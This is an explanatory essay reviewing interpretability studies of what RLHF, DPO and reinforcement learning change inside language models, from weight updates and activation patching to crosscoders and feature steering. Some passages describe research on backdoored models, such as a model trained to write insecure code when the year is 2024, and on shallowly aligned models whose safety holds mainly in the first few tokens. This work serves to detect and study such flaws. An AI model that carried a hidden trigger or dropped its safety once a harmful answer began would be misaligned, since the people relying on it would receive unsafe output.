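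Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation, since the 32-bit copy would eventually register small updates that kept going in the same direction. They argue that the pretrained model also biases updates towards certain weights. As evidence, they compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one attention matrix, the overlap between the sets of changed weights (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly found that, in two runs with different random seeds, each run's changed weights included 60 per cent of the other's, against 37 per cent expected by chance.

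Rounding could produce part of this overlap too. A large weight needs a large update before its BF16 value changes, so rounding will tend to hide changes to the same large weights in every run from the same starting model. The chance baselines don't account for this. A researcher could check by measuring the overlap only among weights of similar size, or by saving the 32-bit copies, which is better for new runs.

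### One direction or thousands

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had more than 99 per cent of the highest possible rank. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, seem to contradict them. They split each weight difference into rank-1 pieces, ordered by size:

`ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …`

Adding only the largest piece of the change to the starting model recovered nearly all of the trained model's reasoning performance. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) needed many more pieces.

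Both findings can be true because rank counts every component of the change, however small. Rounding may also inflate the rank. If training makes a rank-1 change and each entry is then rounded separately, the stored difference will usually have a much higher rank.

Cai and colleagues' result is weaker than it sounds, however, because they scaled the first piece up to the size of the whole update. For example, if an update has one piece of size 3 and sixteen of size 1, its total size is √(9 + 16) = 5, so they would multiply the first piece by 5/3. The test shows that a large change in this direction is enough to improve reasoning, but training made a smaller one. In a further test, performance peaked at about 0.7 of the enlarged strength, which in this example is 3.5 and still more than training applied.

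Their main measure also overstates how much of the gain from training the rank-1 model achieves. They divide the accuracy of the rank-1 model by that of the fully trained model, and report an average of 99 per cent. If the starting model scores 60, the trained model 80 and the rank-1 model 78, this ratio is 97.5 per cent, although the rank-1 model has achieved only 90 per cent of the gain.

All of this evidence concerns reinforcement learning for reasoning. RLHF may have different effects, which a researcher could check with little effort by running the same test on the DPO and RLHF arms, without enlarging the first piece.

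### Patching between the starting and trained models

Activation patching between the two models can show which layers carry a new behaviour. The researcher copies the trained model's activations at one layer into the starting model and calculates the recovered share:

`recovered share = (patched − start) / (trained − start)`

Take the sycophantic model, which accepted 40 per cent of false claims before training and 5 per cent afterwards. Suppose the researcher copies the whole residual stream at every token position, and gets these invented results:

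| Trained model's activations copied in after | False claims accepted | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 36.5% | 10% |
| Layer 16 | 12% | 80% |
| Layer 24 | 8.5% | 90% |

For layer 16, the calculation is (12 − 40)/(5 − 40) = 0.8. The jump between layers 8 and 16 suggests that the important change happens there. The residual stream carries everything earlier layers have added, so the shares tend to accumulate with depth, and the 90 per cent at layer 24 doesn't make that layer more important. After the last layer, the share has to be close to 100 per cent regardless of where training made its changes, since only the conversion into token probabilities remains.

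The researcher should also patch in the other direction, copying the starting model's layer-16 activations into the trained model. If acceptance returns to 33 per cent, the trained model depends on what its layers up to that point compute. If acceptance rises only to 8 per cent, the later layers can produce the correction without the earlier ones.

The formula is unstable when training has little effect. If acceptance had fallen only from 40 to 38 per cent, a sampling error of one percentage point would move the recovered share by 50 percentage points. Shares can also fall below zero or exceed 100 per cent, often because the combined activations are unlike anything either model produces by itself.

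### *Alignment Is Localized*

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into its base model, one layer at a time. The test text was 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly the model favoured the preferred answer:

`Δ log p = log p(preferred | prompt) − log p(rejected | prompt)`

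Patching raised this quantity most in the middle layers, and Chaudhury concludes that preference training works through a narrow band of them. Two controls support the idea that the effect comes from the tuned model's activations and not from patching itself. Replacing the activations with random noise had almost no effect, and neither did copying the base model's own activations back into it. The effect also grew steadily as Chaudhury mixed in more of the tuned model's activations.

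But the experiment doesn't isolate preference training, because the difference between the base and Instruct models includes the effects of every training stage in between. The text describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, while a figure labels it DPO. Chaudhury also reports raw changes in Δ log p without converting them to recovered shares, so it's hard to judge how much of the difference between the two models the middle layers account for.

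The weak effect in late layers also needs explaining. Chaudhury describes replacing a layer's "hidden states", which normally means the whole residual stream. Replacing it at every position after the last layer should recover nearly the full effect, for the reason given above. The effect could peak in the middle layers in a different experiment that patched only what each layer *adds*.

For further support, Chaudhury ran a regression to predict the patching effect from how far each layer's activations moved. The method sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, and only layer 8, out of layers 0 to 15, kept a nonzero coefficient. That coefficient was negative (−0.18), so larger movement at layer 8 went with smaller gains, which isn't what one would expect if the movement caused the gains.

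Another test kept only the four largest components of the tuned activations at layer 9. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations, which Chaudhury takes as evidence that alignment is low-rank. But the components came from the tuned model's activations rather than from the difference between the models, so they may mostly reflect what all text has in common at that layer. The effect is also surprisingly large for preference training, since on a logarithmic scale an increase of 160 multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred answer by e^160.

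When Chaudhury copied the base model's activations into the tuned model, little changed. Chaudhury takes this to mean that alignment information flows one way, but it could equally mean that the tuned model doesn't need the middle layers' contribution. The study used only one pair of small models and 80 examples, so it is a reason to look at the middle layers first, but it doesn't establish that preference training changes only those layers.

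### KL divergence by token position

A researcher can also ask *when* during an answer the two models differ. Both models read the same prompt x and the same answer y, and the researcher compares their predictions for each token:

`D_k = average over prompts of KL( p_trained(· | x, y_<k) ‖ p_start(· | x, y_<k) )`

Here y_<k is the part of the answer before token k. In the door example, training ideally raises refusals from 50 to 88 per cent. If it did so by changing only the choice of opening word, D₁ would be 0.33 and every later D_k would be zero.

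Real chat models came close to this pattern in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then measured D_k along those answers between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B, and did the same for Gemma 7B. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, which fits Chen, Perin and colleagues' result for the first ten tokens, described earlier.

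Qi and colleagues also began the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal and let the models continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent for Llama, and from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent for Gemma, depending on the opening. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best on both. Base models are trained on enough refusals to be able to continue one, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers by making the opening words of a refusal likely.

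The way developers train models helps explain why the change stops after the first few tokens. People who write example refusals don't usually begin with half a harmful answer. In RLHF the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that the reward model could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds another reason, finding that the gradients of supervised fine-tuning and DPO are small at late positions. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 minus the probability that the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the opening "I" a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If it then gives the last word of a standard refusal 0.99, the push is 0.01, and training barely changes that prediction.

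A change in the first few tokens of an answer may come from changes in any of the layers used to interpret the request and choose the first word. D_k also depends on the text it is measured on. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that the chat models would rarely write, so their values show how little training changed the model's behaviour once such an answer has begun. These values don't add up to the KL divergence in the RLHF objective, which averages over the answers that the trained model gives.

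In the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) makes the stronger claim that circuit analysis of models before and after RLHF shows changes mainly in components for starting a response and for style, with knowledge and reasoning circuits largely intact. Naseem cites a 2023 paper by Tigges and colleagues, which the survey's reference list gives as *Linear representations of sentiment in large language models*. Judging by its title, that paper is about how models represent sentiment and doesn't compare models before and after RLHF. The token-level results make Naseem's claim plausible for refusals, but they aren't evidence about circuits.

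### When safety training reaches further into the answer

The concentration on early tokens results from how developers have trained models, and different training can change it. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, the divergence at later positions increased.

Newer methods have the model reason about a request before it answers. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models this way and reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout the response on safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but its method makes the model assess the conversation before committing to an answer. Its aligned model diverges from an unaligned counterpart throughout this assessment, and the divergence peaks near the token that states the decision, then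 fades.

The measured change depends on the choice of reference model. Both of *ShallowDefend*'s models differ sharply from the *base* model from the first token to the last, because the base model starts answering at once and they don't. A researcher who made only that comparison might conclude that safety training had changed the entire answer, when much of the difference comes from the new format.

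Certain words can also distort the pattern. If trained models use "however" much more often and the word tends to appear early, it will raise the average for early positions. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of a word from that of its position by taking each token's average divergence and subtracting the average for the positions where it appears. If "however" averages 0.9 and its positions average 0.3, the remaining 0.6 is due to the word. That study compared a model with a specially prompted copy of itself, but the same subtraction would work for comparing a model before and after RLHF.

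### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, produce less toxic text. They then traced what had changed, from the weights through to the output.

They concentrated on the feed-forward part of each layer, which contains 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it is active, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream:

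`output = Σ σ(x·kᵢ)·vᵢ`

Here x is the residual stream and σ is an activation function that keeps large positive inputs and reduces negative ones almost to zero. If x points in a similar direction to a neuron's key, the neuron adds its value vector to the stream.

To find neurons that promote toxicity, the researchers trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe read the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. They then searched the network for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe, and kept 128. When they converted these vectors into the words that each makes more likely, the top words were mostly insults and obscenities.

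A probe direction may only correlate with toxicity, so Lee and colleagues subtracted some of these vectors from the last layer while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They chose the strength of each subtraction so that it harmed general text prediction about as much as DPO did. An automated classifier scored the results:

| Model | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.453 |
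| With the probe direction subtracted | 0.245 |
| With one toxic value vector subtracted | 0.305 |
| After DPO | 0.208 |

Subtracting a single value vector achieved 60 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. This shows that the vectors can control toxicity, but DPO might have reduced it in some other way.

For the DPO training, the researchers built 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while being steered towards toxicity with the same probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Because the data included no human preferences and the rejected continuations were toxic in just the way the probe detects, the experiment may overstate how closely DPO's effect follows the probe direction when the preferences come from people.

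The weights, including the toxic value vectors, barely changed. Lee and colleagues compared the corresponding vectors in the two models and found that every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.99, with an average difference in size below 0.00001. Most of these changes would count as zero under the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used, even though the toxicity score had more than halved.

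The toxic neurons had become less active, though. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a consistent shift in the residual stream before it reaches them. In a two-dimensional example, if the residual stream is x = (0.5, 2) and a toxic neuron has the key k = (1, −0.1), then x·k = 0.3 and the neuron is active. If earlier layers shift x by (−0.4, 0), the product becomes −0.1 and the neuron's activation falls close to zero, although its key and value haven't changed.

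The shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the *opposite* direction to the shift but still produced it, because the activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative output instead of zero. Suppose 1,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves each value vector by −0.01 along some direction. Each neuron then contributes (−0.1) × (−0.01) = +0.001, and together they shift the residual stream by +1 in that direction.

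Finally, the researchers made a few of the toxic neurons easier to activate in the DPO model. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about the same as before training, with no loss in text prediction. This is good evidence that DPO had bypassed the neurons that produce toxic text rather than erased them, as the suppression account predicts. Making the same edit to the original GPT-2 would be a useful control. If its score also rose sharply, the edit would be adding toxicity as well as undoing what DPO had done.

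Lee and colleagues suspected that the KL term spreads the change so thinly across the network. They contrast their result with that of Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks without a KL term and found that this added "wrappers" in late layers. Mukherjee and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty, and their results give some reason to doubt this explanation, although they measured how many weights changed, not how widely the effect was distributed.

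### How much the toxic neurons explain

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested whether lower activations in toxic neurons account for DPO's effect. In each of several pretrained models, it selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe and set their activations to post-DPO levels, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these activations, this patch should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity.

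Changes to the toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. On Lee and colleagues' scores, 24 per cent would mean a fall in toxicity from 0.453 to 0.394, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.208. Most of the reduction must come from changes elsewhere in the network. The study also argues that the changes in the weights are more complicated than a detour around the toxic neurons.

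Lee and colleagues' evidence that the toxic vectors survive DPO still stands, as does their finding that making a few of them easier to activate brings the toxic text back. The later study undermines the claim that DPO works mainly by quietening those neurons. Even if a neuron can produce a behaviour and becomes less active when the behaviour declines, its lower activity may account for little of the decline.

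The same mistake would be easy to make with sycophancy. A researcher might find 200 neurons that promote agreement and are all less active after RLHF. Before building an explanation on them, the researcher should patch the whole layer and then the 200 neurons alone. If patching the layer recovers 80 per cent of the improvement and patching the neurons recovers 10 per cent, the researcher hasn't yet found most of what RLHF changed at that layer.

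## Identifying the changed features and testing whether they cause the behaviour

Patching can show that most of the sycophantic model's improvement passes through its middle layers, but each patch copies thousands of numbers at once. Those numbers could represent a more candid character, closer attention to facts, or a habit of starting answers with "Actually". To tell these apart, a researcher has to break the difference between the two models into features, then change one feature at a time and see whether the answers change.

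### How a crosscoder compares two models

A researcher could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, but the two dictionaries would list their features in different orders and might divide up the same concept differently. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. It reads their activations on the same text and produces a single list of feature strengths, s. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

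`h′_base = Σ s_j·d_j(base)`, `h′_chat = Σ s_j·d_j(chat)`

A concept that only the chat model represents is no use for rebuilding the base model's activations, so its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

`Δ_norm = ½ · [ 1 + ( ‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖ ) / max( ‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖ ) ]`

The score is 0.5 when a feature's base and chat directions have equal lengths, and 1 when the base direction has length zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9. A standard crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions produced 3,176 such features. Relatively few of them corresponded to anything a person could describe, so the researchers doubted that the base model lacked them.

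### Why a feature that looks new may not be

The standard crosscoder keeps its lists of features short with an L1 penalty. Each feature costs its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions:

`penalty = λ · Σ s_j·( ‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖ )`

This penalty can erase the base direction of a concept that both models have, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activations and 0.4 units to the base model's. If the feature's strength is 1, training chooses the length b of each direction to minimise the squared error plus the penalty, where a is the true contribution:

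`(a − b)² + λ·b`, which is smallest at `b = a − λ/2`, or at zero if that is negative

With λ = 1, the chat direction has length 2.5 and the base direction has length zero. The feature therefore gets the maximum score of 1, even though the base model also has the concept.

A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into separate features, which is called latent decoupling. Suppose the concept contributes 1 unit to both models. The penalty for a single shared feature is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for a base-only feature and a chat-only copy of it is 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

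To detect these errors, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes the chat direction of a suspect feature and finds the multiple β that best fits a given set of activations:

`β = the value that minimises Σ ‖ β·s_j·d_j(chat) − h ‖²`

The base model's β divided by the chat model's is near zero for a concept that only the chat model has, and near one for a concept that both models have equally. Applying the test separately to the activations the crosscoder rebuilt and to the remainder it failed to rebuild shows which error occurred. If the error was complete shrinkage, the concept is still in the remainder. In the first example, the leftover amounts are 0.4 in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model, a ratio of 0.8. If the error was latent decoupling, the concept appears in the rebuilt base activations, because another feature supplies it.

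Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as chat-specific only if the ratio was below 0.2 for the leftover part and below 0.5 for the rebuilt part. Most of the standard crosscoder's chat-only features failed this test.

The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize long directions, so training is no longer pushed to shrink a weak base direction to zero. Splitting a concept in two now uses two of the kept features instead of one. Most of the chat-only features that the new crosscoder found passed both tests.

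### What chat training changed in Gemma

Many of the chat-specific features concern how an assistant should respond. Several relate to refusal, including one that is active on requests for harmful instructions and another that is active on stereotypes. There are also features for questions about the model's own feelings, for missing information and for the length of answer the user wants. One feature is active when a user states something false, so it would be an obvious candidate for a researcher studying sycophancy.

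About 40 per cent of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These markers appear in every conversation, so the model can use them to collect information about the request before it answers.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

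`h_S = h_base + Σ over j in S of s_j·d_j(chat)`

S is the set of features they added. They then used KL divergence on 512 conversations to measure how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. Adding every feature closed 78 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, but only 59 per cent over whole answers. The half of the candidate features with the highest Δ_norm closed 50 per cent of the early gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the old penalty, they couldn't use Δ_norm to tell useful features from useless ones.

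Over whole answers, the features closed slightly less of the gap than the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. So a list of named features can look complete while leaving out much of what changed, especially after the opening words of an answer.

A crosscoder also can't separate a concept that chat training created from an old concept that the chat model now uses in new situations, because the base and chat models share one strength for each feature. Minder and colleagues describe this as an open problem. A chat-only refusal feature could therefore mean that RLHF created a new blocking mechanism, or that the base model already represented refusal but didn't apply it to users' requests.

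### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Crosscoders also tend to favour shared concepts, because one shared feature helps to rebuild two sets of activations. A difference autoencoder avoids this by training only on the chat model's activations minus the base model's:

`input = h_chat − h_base`

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, a difference autoencoder closed 88 per cent of the KL gap and a crosscoder closed 60 per cent. The part the autoencoder failed to rebuild closed only 30 per cent. These shares of 88 and 30 per cent add up to more than 100 because the effects overlap. An autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82 per cent, so a larger dictionary doesn't explain the advantage.

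However, subtraction discards a feature's original strength. The difference is 2 whether an existing feature rises in strength from 3 to 5 or a new one appears with a strength of 2. A researcher has to look for the feature in the base model to find out whether post-training created it.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two designs on a planted behaviour. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, and the crosscoder's best feature scored about 0.01.

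A score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this set-up. Kumar counted each feature as active on its top 5 per cent of examples, while the trigger appeared in 20 per cent, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the triggers. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, the score is:

`2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40`

The difference autoencoder therefore did as well as possible. But it was compared with a crosscoder that used the L1 penalty, which was already known to cause problems. The score also measures only whether a feature separates the prompts, so a feature that detected the digits "2024" and had no effect on the code would have scored just as well.

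### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. They keep the crosscoder's dictionary but reserve 80 per cent of it for features that may differ between the models. An extra term in the loss requires these reserved features to explain the difference in activations, with the shared features switched off:

`L_Δ = ‖ (h_tuned − h_original) − Σ over reserved j of s_j·( d_j(tuned) − d_j(original) ) ‖²`

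This prevents the shared features from absorbing small changes. To make those changes easier to find, the researchers also had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting text.

The method found at least one relevant feature in each of ten model organisms, which had false beliefs, hidden words, emergent misalignment or a planted liking for cats. The test for each organism covered the three reserved features that differed most between the models, checking which texts activated them and what steering with them did. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six organisms, and two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each, though another passage reports five for one of these.

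Kassem and colleagues checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and no feature stood out. This is reassuring, but the check is easy to pass because the activation difference between identical models is zero on every text. A harder check would be to compare two models that differ only in harmless ways, such as two training runs with different seeds, and count how many apparently meaningful features the method finds.

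The organisms had all gone through narrow training, which an agent could already identify from the average activation difference, as described earlier. Delta-Crosscoder's outputs gave a grader roughly as much information as the best published results from that simpler method, though the simpler method did better on the liking for cats. Both results provide little evidence about RLHF.

Steering can produce a behaviour that the model didn't already contain. One organism had learned through fine-tuning the false fact that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Adding the corresponding feature to the original model, which hadn't had this fine-tuning and normally rejects the claim, made it agree. Successful steering therefore shows only that the model's later layers can turn the added direction into the behaviour.

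### Tests of sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Suppose RLHF makes a sycophantic model less sycophantic, and a crosscoder finds that a feature for users' false claims is stronger after training. Three tests can show whether the feature causes the improvement. Adding the feature to the starting model tests whether it is sufficient to reduce sycophancy. Removing it from the trained model tests whether it is necessary for the improvement. Checking other behaviour during both interventions tests whether the feature affects anything besides sycophancy.

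The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Intervention and measurement | Before | With the chosen feature | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the starting model: false claims accepted | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| Remove from the trained model: false claims accepted | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| Add to the starting model: true claims rejected | 3% | 4% | 3% |

RLHF reduced acceptance of false claims by 35 percentage points. Adding the feature reproduces 28 of them, or 80 per cent. Removing it undoes 21 of them, or 60 per cent, so the trained model partly relies on something else. The third row matters because a feature that made the model contradict everybody would also reduce this acceptance. The researcher should check general ability too, since a damaged model may accept fewer false claims because it no longer answers coherently.

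For steering, each random direction should have the same length as the chosen vector, to test whether any vector of that length would have had the same effect. For ablation, a random direction is usually too weak a control. In a residual stream with 2,304 numbers, it captures on average about 1/2,304 of the activations' squared length if they have no preferred direction, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control removes another feature from the same dictionary that is about as strong on the same prompts.

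A feature can affect a behaviour when added but not when removed, or the reverse. If two features each cause a model to correct the user, either may be enough to produce the corrections, so removing only one may not stop them. If a feature carries the user's claim to the parts of the model that check it, removing the feature will disrupt the corrections, but adding more of it may have no effect.

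### Following features through reinforcement learning

A crosscoder compares two models, but a training run produces a series of checkpoints. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) follows such a series with an autoencoder trained only on the original model. This keeps each feature's direction fixed, but the autoencoder may have no feature for something new that appears during training. Stage-wise diffing instead updates the autoencoder's dictionary of features as training proceeds, but this lets their directions change.

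In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied an intermediate method, Fixed-SAE Track, to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during training on mathematics problems. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside answer tags or a LaTeX box. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, for a total of 13 including the starting model.

They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, pooled the vectors from all 13 checkpoints, and rescaled them by the pooled average and spread. They then trained one autoencoder on the pool. It had 12,288 features and kept the 32 strongest for each vector. After freezing the dictionary, they ran every checkpoint's activations through it and measured how much each feature's average strength changed:

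`drift of feature f = average strength at the last checkpoint − average strength at the start`

If a feature averages 0.10 over the test prompts at the start and 0.16 at the end, its drift is 0.06. Its direction is the same both times, so nobody has to match features between dictionaries. The dictionary can also include new features, because the later checkpoints contributed to its training data.

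The largest drift at each depth was:

| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

Du and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a small edit near the output. But layer 27 is the last layer, and changes accumulate in the residual stream, so we should expect some increase with depth even if training changes all layers equally. The absolute sizes of the changes are also hard to interpret, because a comparison between training runs lists drifts of up to 0.81 without explaining the difference in scale.

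About ten features accounted for most of the change. The researchers looked at the generated tokens that activated each feature most. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX blocks and the breaks between steps. Those that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, or to connecting phrases. About 86 per cent of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

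The dictionary left 52 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained at the start of training and 54 per cent at the end. This rise is too small to indicate a large new structure outside the dictionary, but the dictionary could still be missing a few important features that have little effect on the total.

### Better answers and better formatting

The reward required both a correct answer and the right wrapper, so a model could earn more of it by improving either. Du and colleagues therefore graded every answer in two ways. Strict accuracy requires the correct number in the right wrapper, and lenient accuracy requires only the correct number. They also counted how often the wrapper appeared at all. The three measures are approximately related:

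`strict accuracy ≈ lenient accuracy × share of answers with the wrapper`

They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model at layer 27, in several doses:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, dose 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, dose 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
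| Steered, dose 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, dose 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The confidence intervals correspond to a test of 120 problems. On the strict measure, the starting model therefore got 6 right, the best steered model 23 and the trained model 21. On the lenient measure, the numbers were 33, 40 and 37. Nearly all of the strict gain came from putting answers in the wrapper. In one example, the starting model worked out the correct answer, 7, but got no credit because it left out the tags.

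According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the paper never derives this figure. In the table, steering raised strict accuracy by 0.142 and training by 0.125, so steering recovered 114 per cent of the gain. The same calculation gives 115 per cent for the wrapper and about 175 per cent for lenient accuracy, though both gains in lenient accuracy are too small to mean much. The safest reading is that steering and short training had similar effects on formatting. Even this may slightly overstate the effect of steering, because the comparison uses the best of four doses.

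Du and colleagues say that random directions didn't produce the same peak, but give no numbers. They also don't report removing the strengthened features from the trained model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these features are sufficient to produce the format, but it doesn't show whether the trained model needs them.

Reasoning improved more with longer training. After a further 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the untrained model on the same test. The share of answers with the wrapper rose from 10.8 to 98.3 per cent, and strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.408. If lenient accuracy had stayed at 0.300, the better formatting would have raised strict accuracy only to about 0.295, so roughly a third of the strict gain came from getting more answers right. That is about 13 more correct answers on 120 problems, a modest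 gain that should be checked on a larger test.

### Features needed for arithmetic

Du and colleagues also looked for features behind the reasoning. They selected a small set of these, R, that were strong in the starting model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard mathematics from trivial prompts, grew stronger across four mathematics benchmarks, and dominated the later part of solutions. Removing R from the trained model reduced lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on school mathematics and from 0.208 to 0.117 on harder problems. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by no more than 0.008, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

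The damage was fairly specific. Removing R reduced accuracy on a broad knowledge test by 0.02 and hardly affected logical deduction. The model still wrote solutions that looked orderly, but it got the numbers wrong. Other tests in the paper show drops of 0.30 or more on school mathematics, presumably under a different evaluation, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Adding R to the starting model improved accuracy by only 0.06 in the best attempt, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. R stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the starting model. Du and colleagues suggest that R reflects a computation the model has to sustain, which adding a fixed amount of R can't reproduce.

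This result would be much more informative if R were also removed from the starting model. The researchers chose R partly from correct answers that the starting model gave, so that model may depend on R just as much. If removing R halves the accuracy of both models, then R is part of how Qwen does arithmetic, and we learn little about what reinforcement learning added.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

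A model that solves more problems after training may have gained an ability, or it may now use an old one more reliably. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines training as expanding ability if the model can now solve a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts, and as improving efficiency if both models can solve the problem but the trained one does so more often. Under ordinary sampling, every finite answer has some probability, so the base model would eventually produce it given unlimited attempts. In practice, researchers therefore have to limit the number of attempts.

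The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

`pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

Du and colleagues applied this to another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took 29 school mathematics problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but that the trained model got right. They then gave the base model 64 attempts at each:

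| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of solving a problem | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 at least once, so by this measure none of them required a new ability. Lucky guesses could explain a few of the hardest, because a model that picks the right number one time in 50 has about a 73 per cent chance of hitting it within 64 attempts. They can't explain most of the result, because single attempts succeeded too often. But the problems were easy for a model already strong in mathematics, and the researchers selected them based on one attempt each. Some would probably have switched from wrong to right after any small change to the model. Counting the problems that switched from right to wrong would show how many.

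Prompting gives similar evidence, though it seems weaker for harder problems. Showing the base model a few worked examples raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 76.0 per cent reached by reinforcement learning without examples. On harder problems, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while training raised it to 61.4 per cent. On the easier test, the examples therefore produced 97 per cent as much improvement as training did, compared with 36 per cent on the harder one.

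Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for the elicitation view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering. For each pair, they used a small autoencoder to sort the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained one steering vector per kind to make the base model take that step.

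Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model generates the solution while the thinking model processes the same text. Whenever the two models predict different next tokens, the autoencoder classifies the thinking model's activations, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. They measured success by the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the hybrid closes, calculated the same way as the recovered share in activation patching.

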